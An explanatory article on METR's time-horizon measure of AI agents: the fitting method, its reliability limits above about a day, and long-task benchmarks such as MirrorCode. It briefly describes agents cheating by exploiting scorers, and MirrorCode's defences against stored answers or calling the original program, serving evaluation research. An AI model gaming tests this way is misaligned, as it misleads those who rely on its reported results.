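# Measuring AI agents on tasks that take people weeks or months

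## What a time horizon is and how it is measured

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer. A program called the scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results to the model until the agent submits its work. The agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself runs.

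METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) set out the method and applied it to 12 of the most capable models released between 2019 and 2025. The time horizon kept doubling over those years, and forecasters have since extended the trend to tasks of weeks and months. But in the task suite that METR used for most of 2026, 197 of 228 tasks take a person less than eight hours.

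Time horizons address a problem with ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Models start near the bottom of a new benchmark and eventually solve nearly everything in it, so scores from 2019 and 2025 come from different tests and cannot go on one chart. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that he and his colleagues wanted a single vertical axis for all those years. They also wanted to capture something that hard exam questions miss: models can solve mathematics Olympiad problems that very few people can, yet fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts both on the same scale.

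### From tasks to pass rates

METR begins by collecting tasks, and its first suite, TH1, held 170. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. Another 66 were single steps of a developer's work, each a few seconds long, which gave the weak models of 2019 and 2020 some tasks they could pass. One of these, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A task of just under an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rule. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics chip. In January 2026 METR released an enlarged suite,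 TH1.1, with 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1.

Every task has to make sense to a newcomer and end in something a program can check, which partly explains why nearly all of them involve code. Rein gave two other reasons. The dangers that most concern METR involve software, through cyberattacks and AI research, and AI developers put most of their effort into software. He granted that the developers' focus biases the result upwards as an estimate for other kinds of work.

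To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For example, successes at 2, 3 and 12 hours have a geometric mean of about 4.2 hours and an ordinary average of about 5.7. When METR has no reliable timing, it uses estimates, mostly from experts.

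METR's staff then try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. For the real test, they launch six independent runs per task (the 2025 paper used eight), each with a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In principle, the total of more than a thousand runs could finish in a day. But according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to look for cheating, meaning runs that gain a passing score by exploiting the scorer without doing the task.

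Each run is scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but others produce a graded score, and for these METR sets a passing threshold at human level. For an HCAST task, the threshold is the target score that the human baseliners were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If the threshold is above 90%, an agent that does 90% of a job counts the same as one that does nothing.

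### The curve

The last step turns a list of pass rates into one number. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success *p* from the human time *t* of a task:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the right, *a* reflects how capable the agent is, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*, and the 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the horizon itself as one of the fitted quantities, which gives the same result.

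For the 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.386/*b*)

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and let *b* be 0.6. (This value is illustrative and does not come from METR's fit to any particular model.) With *t* in hours, log₂(16) is 4, so *a* is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The exponent is −1.386/0.6, or about −2.31, and 2 to that power is about 0.2. The 80% horizon is then about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives a predicted success rate at any other length:

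| Human time of the task | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.4 | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 1.4 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 40 hours (a work week) | −0.8 | 31% |
| 167 hours (a work month) | −2.0 | 12% |

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. With *b* at 0.4, the same 16-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of only 1.4 hours, and with *b* at 1, about 6 hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* between roughly 0.54 and 0.69, so the example is realistic for the models they tested. The bottom two rows of the table are calculated from the curve alone, with no test results at those lengths, because the longest task in TH1 takes a person about 30 hours.

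The method resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, except that METR sets each task's difficulty beforehand from human time instead of inferring it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This lets METR state the result in hours, but it also makes the approach depend on human time being a decent guide to what agents find hard. It was a decent guide on TH1, where Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success on the logarithm of human time and got an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit).

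Filan raised a fair objection to this. For people who know how to do both, multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand may take about as long as solving a simple differential equation, but the equation is harder in the sense that far fewer people can solve it. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. He suggested, speculatively, that what remains is closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to agency in general. The time horizon will seem an odd measure of difficulty to anyone who thinks rare knowledge is what makes work hard, but it is easier to defend as a measure of how long a sequence of steps an agent can carry through.

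### What the number does not mean

The time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, as one of the 2025 paper's main authors clarified for METR (2026). People often misread the chart, according to an MIT Technology Review story relayed by Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The most common mistake is to take the horizon for the time that an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may run for only 20 minutes.

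A time horizon does not measure how much of a job an agent can do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day, because the people METR times on each task start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can grade, and the agents in the 2025 paper did worse on "messier" tasks than on clean ones of the same length. Outside software, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude from one kind of work to another.

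An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours might reliably solve half of all two-hour tasks, have an even chance at each of them, or fall somewhere in between. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fell in between. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. A second attempt therefore helps on some tasks but not others, and the horizon alone doesn't show which tasks those are.

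Time horizon estimates can be imprecise. METR's January 2026 estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

### What counts as one task

METR requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Without this rule, anyone could create a very long task by combining short ones. A thousand separate one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and searching ten million words for specific pieces of information doesn't count as a longer task than searching a short text. A thousand people, or a thousand parallel copies of an agent, could divide up either job and finish quickly.

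METR's model of a long task is the repair of a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task is long because its steps depend on one another. This rule is easy to apply at the extremes but harder in the middle, since a lot of real work, such as a large software project, splits only partly into independent pieces. The rule also explains why METR's clarification uses the term *serial* labour. A month of work by one person and a day of work by 20 people cost about the same in wages but can have very different time horizons.

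### The trend, and why forecasters want weeks and months

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Over that period it rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. With TH1.1, METR found a similar doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less (METR, 2026), so the last two doubling times are, if anything, a little too short. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is about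 twice as fast as the original trend but slower than the 89-day estimate from January. Because the task suites differ, these estimates are weak evidence that the pace is still quickening.

The doubling time can be estimated more reliably than any single horizon. If a suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope of the trend line hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), working outside METR, tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

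Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the steady doubling of time horizons to one work month, or 167 hours, for two reasons. Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees begin to be useful, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the context of a workplace as they do. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such a system would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability. Their central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks in mid-2029.

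When agents reach a horizon of one work month depends heavily on the doubling time. From a horizon of 16 hours, a work month is about 3.4 doublings away, which takes two years at seven months per doubling and one year at 3.6. Influential forecasts predict that agents will do tasks in 2027 that would take a person years, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website that disputes them with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasts can also be too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally,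 because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

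## Why the estimate breaks down above about a day

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model had begun to solve the longest tasks in METR's suite. Only tasks that an agent often fails can show where its success rate drops to 50%. If an agent passes nearly everything up to 20 hours, its results are compatible with a horizon of 30, 60 or 200 hours, and the suite has reached its ceiling.

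Ordinary benchmarks also have a ceiling, but it is easy to see when models reach it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but the best models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no maximum score, so the estimates don't bunch together near a limit. They keep rising while the confidence interval stretches upwards, and a reader who looks only at the point estimates sees progress speeding up. In April 2026, Lee concluded that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

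### A handful of long tasks

Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take a person eight hours or more, only five take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. The longest are intricate but well specified. One from the first suite, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write functions that process payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any payment twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes. Another, which takes about 30 hours, is to fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even though its wheels slip.

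When an estimate depends on only a few tasks, a single result can change it a lot. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agent's slope *b* is known to be 0.6, and that only five tasks, each of 20 hours, determine where its curve crosses 50%. If the agent passes three of them, its success rate at 20 hours is 60% and the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by 0.6, so they reach zero after 0.68 doublings, which puts the horizon at about 32 hours. If the agent passes four, the horizon is about 99 hours.

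| Tasks passed, out of five | Log-odds at 20 hours | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.39 | 4 hours |
| 2 | −0.41 | 12.5 hours |
| 3 | 0.41 | 32 hours |
| 4 | 1.39 | 99 hours |
| 5 | infinite | no upper limit |

Passing four tasks instead of three raises the estimate by 1.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that one extra task is equivalent to about six months of progress.

METR's actual fit uses every task in the suite, which makes it more stable. It also uses six runs per task, but these add less information than six independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that if runs were independent, all of an agent's attempts at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time. Six runs at a 20-hour task therefore give little more information than one or two,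 and five such tasks provide close to five observations.

The real estimates are about as fragile as the example suggests. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. The 14.5-hour figure appears to predate METR's March 2026 correction. The gap between eight and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at the recent pace.

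In December 2025, shash42's *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which TH1 had just 14 tasks. This was a fair reason to distrust small differences between models. But TH1 also had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, most of them too hard for those models, so it could still set an upper limit on their horizons. With Opus 4.6, it became less able to do so.

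### When the slope decides the answer

Because there are few long tasks, the fitted curve at long durations is largely extrapolated from shorter ones. Suppose an agent passes 85% of two-hour tasks and there is no usable evidence about longer ones. Its horizon would be about 15 hours if the slope *b* were 0.6, and about 40 hours if *b* were 0.4. Details of the fitting that hardly affect a one-hour horizon can therefore change a 12-hour one substantially.

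The March 2026 correction concerned one such detail. METR's code had penalized steep slopes, which is a common statistical technique but was a mistake here. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong agent, which passes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated 50% horizon was too long, while the 80% horizon was too short. METR effectively removed the penalty on 3 March.

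Alexander Barry, who analysed the mistake for METR, then looked for other choices that might matter as much. He focused on Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes was closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts heavily against the fit, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to allow for it. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

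Barry also replaced the logistic curve with several others, and reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A simpler version of METR's own model, which gives all agents the same slope, made the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit.

The estimate depends as much on which tasks are in the suite as on the curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from the eight-hour machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, all five of which are public. Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and a fourth in 86% of its runs, whereas Opus 4.5 had passed those four in between 0% and 50% of its runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and Barry thought the scores were legitimate because the model is especially good at optimisation problems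 in general. He took this as an example of how much a few tasks can change a result.

Nearly all of these alternatives lower the estimated 50% horizon, and accounting for errors in the human times would probably lower it too. METR measured those times directly for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. None of these changes alone moves the estimate for Opus 4.6 outside its published interval, so the interval was reasonable, but its middle probably wasn't the best single guess. A figure closer to eight hours than to 12 is probably better.

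### Ninety-nine days

METR released TH1.1 on 29 January 2026, partly to deal with this problem. Its 17 extra long tasks lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart about three weeks later, on 20 February. After the March correction, the upper end for that model was 5.5 times the estimate.

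METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated and called for still longer tasks. On 8 May, 99 days after the release of TH1.1, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours). In the same update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

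The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could still be fairly confident that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, without knowing by how much. The intervals mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite, and both models faced the same ones. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, noted in METR's clarification of January 2026 that the uncertainty in a comparison between two models is therefore somewhat smaller than the uncertainty in either horizon.

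The published figure also understates the ability of the model that Anthropic launched on 7 April. According to Barry, METR tested an early checkpoint, saved before the launch, that seems to have been notably less capable than the released model. So the last point on the TH1.1 chart reflects both a weaker version of the model and a suite too short to measure it.

### Whether 80% success leaves room

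Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written days after METR's update, that the alarm about the ceiling was misplaced. He grants that Mythos Preview had more or less exhausted the suite at 50% success, but he calls that level arbitrary and says "there is plenty of headroom left" on the same tasks at 80% success, and more at 95%.

Measuring at 80% success leaves some room, but not much. With *b* at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, and TH1.1 has plenty of tasks longer than that. The two horizons are 2.3 doublings apart, so at 3.6 months per doubling the 80% horizon reaches 16 hours about eight months after the 50% horizon does. Counting from METR's warning in May 2026, Marcus's room runs out around January 2027. At 95% success the gap is 4.9 doublings, or about a year and a half.

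A slope of 0.6, which puts the 50% and 80% horizons about eight months apart, seems better than the flatter slope of METR's corrected fit. In that fit, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about an hour and ten minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. That gap is 3.4 doublings, or a year, but failures on very short tasks make the fit too flat. When Barry removed those failures, the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours and the 50% horizon fell to nine, which puts them about 2.1 doublings apart.

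A more serious difficulty is that METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve instead of measuring it separately. Kwa points out in a clarification for METR that an agent that gets better at tasks far beyond its horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. Results on long tasks therefore help determine the 80% horizon too, so switching to it doesn't avoid the problem of having too few long tasks.

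Researchers also disagree about how accurate the 80% figures are. METR's analysis of alternative curves suggested that they are too low, by up to a factor of two for recent models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concluded that they are too high by roughly a factor of ten. He refitted the data with a model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and argued that METR's numbers describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. In his model, average success over easy and hard tasks falls below 80% at much shorter task lengths. The two analyses address somewhat different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but an estimate this disputed is a poor replacement for the 50% horizon.

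Measuring horizons at very high success rates would require a different task suite. Kwa estimated that for a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of a suite's tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The tasks would also have to be short, because with *b* at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

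Marcus is more convincing when he says that users can learn little about reliability from a 50% horizon. Kwa agrees that some work is not worth handing to an agent that succeeds less than 98% of the time. But this limits how the number can be used, which is a separate problem from the suite's difficulty in measuring strong agents. Marcus also complained that METR looked only at jobs of a day or two, when software engineers may work on projects that last months or years. METR would need longer tasks to address that complaint.

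### How fast the tasks have to grow

The tasks that agents can complete keep getting longer while a longer suite is being built. The table gives the time available to build one at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and at the original seven months.

| From a 16-hour horizon to | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours (the longest task in TH1.1) | 0.9 | 3 months | 6 months |
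| 40 hours (a work week) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |

If Mythos Preview had a 16-hour horizon at its launch in April 2026, the faster pace gives agents a work-week horizon around the end of August 2026 and a work-month horizon around April 2027. Even these dates may be late, because METR tested a weaker version and reported its result as a minimum.

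The suite also needs tasks much longer than the horizon it measures. With *b* at 0.6, an agent passes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 23% of tasks four times as long. TH1.1's longest task is about twice the length at which METR stopped trusting the results. By the same ratio, a suite for 40-hour horizons needs tasks of about 80 hours, and one for work-month horizons needs tasks of about two work-months.

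Adding longer tasks would only postpone the breakdown. If METR doubled the length of its longest tasks and had enough of them, the longest horizon it could measure would also double. A suite that extended to 167 hours, and was otherwise like TH1.1, could measure horizons up to about 90 hours. That is 2.5 doublings beyond TH1.1's limit, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. TH1.1 came out ten months after TH1, even though METR built it mostly from existing tasks.

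METR published its next suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026, which was 196 days after its warning and too late to keep up with the faster pace. TH2 includes tasks that take people far longer. A horizon that doubled every 110 days would have grown from 16 hours to about 55 hours between the warning and TH2's release.

### Whether human time still tracks difficulty

All of these calculations assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. METR's curve has this assumption built in because it uses a single value of *b* for tasks of every length. If the assumption fails beyond 30 hours, adding more long tasks will not be enough to make the time horizon reliable. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

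They started from the version of METR's curve that had predicted best in Barry's comparison, in which all agents share one slope. Their first model changes one thing. Where METR has the logarithm of human time, they put a function of it, *f*:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* − *b* · *f*( log₂(*t*) )

As before, *a* is the agent's ability, and *b* and *f* are the same for every agent. The function *f* is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can rise at varying rates but never fall. If the best-fitting *f* is a straight line, the model reduces to the original one. METR had already tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each agent, which probably required more data than it had.

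Their second model separates the difficulty of a task from its human time. Each task has its own difficulty, written θ, which takes the place of *f* in the formula above:

θ = *f*( log₂(*t*) ) + family effect + task effect

The suite has 79 families, which are groups of similar tasks. The family and task effects allow two four-hour tasks to differ in difficulty, and the typical size of these effects can change with human time. The model also includes a correlation between repeated runs, so that six identical outcomes on one task don't count as six independent pieces of evidence. It estimates the difficulty of each task, the ability of each agent and the shape of *f* from all the passes and failures together. To get a horizon, Nguyen and Fithian average an agent's chance of success over the range of difficulties that a new task of a given length might have, and look for the length at which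 the average is 50%.

More flexible models always fit existing data better, so the researchers tested theirs on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways (four scoring rules, each with three ways of weighting the tasks). Both new models beat the shared-slope version on all 12, and the shared-slope version had beaten METR's published method on 11. The advantage is clearest when all agents are pooled. For most individual agents, the uncertainty is too large to tell which model predicts better.

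The estimated *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore hardly more difficult for agents than one that takes two minutes. The estimates change most for the six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 generation, and some of the new ones fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

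The three fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch does not change the recent estimates or help with the ceiling. It does make 99% horizons even more doubtful, because a 16-hour agent's 99% horizon would be around five minutes, and at that length human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities of the agents in their second model, rescaled to fit the axis of METR's chart, and the points landed almost exactly on METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Their own time horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's straight-line method may therefore have been measuring general ability, estimated from results on every task in the suite, more than the human time at which an agent's success rate drops to 50%. This match depends on *f* being nearly straight overall. They do not dispute the exponential growth, since release dates play no part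 in the fitting. But they argue that if *f* is bent, the number on METR's chart shouldn't be called a time horizon, even if it remains a useful measure.

They suggest two checks on any suite that uses human time as its scale. The first, predictiveness, is whether human time predicts success at all. The second, comparability, is whether multiplying human time by the same factor adds the same difficulty anywhere on the scale. METR's software tasks do well on predictiveness except in the flat stretch, where comparability also fails. Nguyen and Fithian assume, without testing, that the tasks are representative and that the human times are meaningful.

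Human time predicts AI success even less well for some other kinds of work. When Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to new domains for METR in 2025, they found only a weak link between human time and success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure there. The method worked for mathematics, where horizons were similar to those for software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, reported in 2026 that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work.

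The estimate may be unreliable for software too. On SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success, though price should be a reasonable proxy for the hours a job took. Kwa wrote for METR that he still didn't know why there was none. Price may simply be a bad guide to hours, but the result is a reason not to assume that the link METR found between task length and success in its own tasks holds for other software tasks.

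Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the nearly straight line should continue for tasks beyond 30 hours, and they sketch a possible future in which *f* bends again after one day. There is reason to expect some change, because every task in METR's suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others, as Kwa points out.

A bend in the relationship between difficulty and human time would change forecasts considerably. Suppose agents' ability keeps rising at the pace that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months. If each doubling of human time keeps adding the same amount of difficulty, an agent would go from a 16-hour horizon to a work month in about 12 months. If each doubling beyond 30 hours adds only half as much difficulty, this would take about eight months, and if each adds twice as much, about 21. TH1.1 can't distinguish these cases,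 because the three curves are identical up to its longest task.

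## Building tasks that take a person weeks or months

Only results on longer tasks can show which of these curves is right. A usable month-long task must be a single piece of work that can't be split among helpers. It also needs instructions complete enough for a newcomer, the same environment for every agent, a solution no model has seen, and a way to tell success from failure.

For shorter tasks, METR met these conditions by choosing small, isolated pieces of work, and Kwa and colleagues listed what that choice left out. A program scores every task, and no task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalise a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Much real work that takes an hour fits this description, but very little work that takes a month does.

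### Why each condition gets harder with length

METR's rule against divisible work excludes month-long projects that a team would split up, and a test without other agents excludes projects that depend on colleagues. The remaining tasks are long and solitary, and they are probably a small part of what people spend months on.

Longer tasks need longer instructions. In HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, instructions typically run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The payment-processing task of nearly 24 hours needed 3,000 words, and at the same ratio a month-long task would need about 21,000. Employees rarely get instructions this long, because they can ask questions and know things that nobody has written down. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge context, and give the example of a software maintainer who guesses the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same program.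 Whoever creates a month-long task must write out the necessary context or choose work that needs little of it. A complete specification also removes part of the work, since working out what to build can take up much of a real project.

The environment has to stay frozen so that models released a year apart face the same test. A one-hour task may need only a few files on an isolated computer. Longer tasks draw on more of the outside world, which the task's author has to copy. In a mathematics benchmark described below, the agents had no internet access, so the developers gave them an offline snapshot of 476,000 research papers. But a frozen environment leaves out the changes that happen during a real month of work, when prices move, colleagues change the code and customers change their minds.

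Kwa and colleagues said they avoided tasks that a single error can ruin, partly to keep down the cost of timing people. If a baseliner makes a fatal error on day 20 of a month-long task, METR has paid for most of a month of work without getting a successful time.

Solutions to long tasks are harder to keep secret because long projects worth doing tend to leave traces online. METR withholds most of its tasks so that developers don't train on them, accidentally or deliberately. A person can invent a new one-hour puzzle in about a day, but an original month-long project takes far longer to design, and someone has to show that it is possible. For this reason, METR had people complete every task in its first suite at least once. The same check on a month-long task takes a month of skilled work.

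Scoring also limits what the task can be. A program can easily check a converted data file, but automatic scoring requires the answer to take a particular form, which makes tasks less open-ended and leaves less room for judgment. A month-long project usually has many acceptable outcomes, and choosing among them is part of the work.

Each design researchers have tried solves some of these problems by giving up on others. The designs also differ in what makes their tasks long. A task can take an agent thousands of steps even if a person could finish it quickly, and METR's scale is based only on human time.

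### Rebuilding an existing program

One way around the specification problem is to have agents rebuild existing software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI built with METR and released in full in June 2026, the agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It can run the original on any input and observe the output, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. Epoch AI describes these materials as a precise specification that leaves the agent to work out how to satisfy it. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, cryptography software and programming language interpreters.

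Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly on all of them. The agent never sees some of the tests (34% on average), so it can't pass by storing a table of the right answers. Scoring takes place in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so a program that secretly calls the original would fail. Epoch also instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

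In the best-known result from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes the job would take an engineer without AI help between two and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure because the benchmark requires all of them. The failed test covered a rarely used command for editing dates, and most customers would still accept the work.

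The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the benchmark, 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

MirrorCode's larger tasks would probably take a person a long time, but nobody knows how long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an unaided engineer weeks to months. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who did most of the work on the benchmark, said in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, recorded before the release, that such times are guesses without data behind them. He called his own figure of several weeks for another 16,000-line program that agents had rebuilt "extremely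 speculative". The range for gotree is two to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours. The ends of that range are 3.1 doublings apart, which is about 11 months of progress at the recent pace, so a result on gotree is weak evidence of where an agent belongs on METR's chart.

The tasks also look easy for their length. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass about 20% of 80-hour tasks and 4% of 680-hour tasks. A few successes on programs of this size fit the lower figure of 80 hours but would be surprising near the upper one. Adamczewski attributes the successes to exact specifications, which let agents work out how much they have left to do. MirrorCode's agents can also run the visible tests at any time, which few people on a month-long project can do. Gotree may also be easier to split than METR's rule would allow. Once the program's common structure exists, several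 engineers could presumably divide its 40 commands among themselves.

All but three of MirrorCode's target programs are public, and models have probably seen the source code of many of them in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had apparently memorised. This suggests that memorisation did not decide the results, though Epoch can't rule out that it helped. METR hoped that MirrorCode would supply the long tasks its suite lacked. But someone replying for METR in the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* wrote that it had turned out to be less representative of the kinds of task already in the suite.

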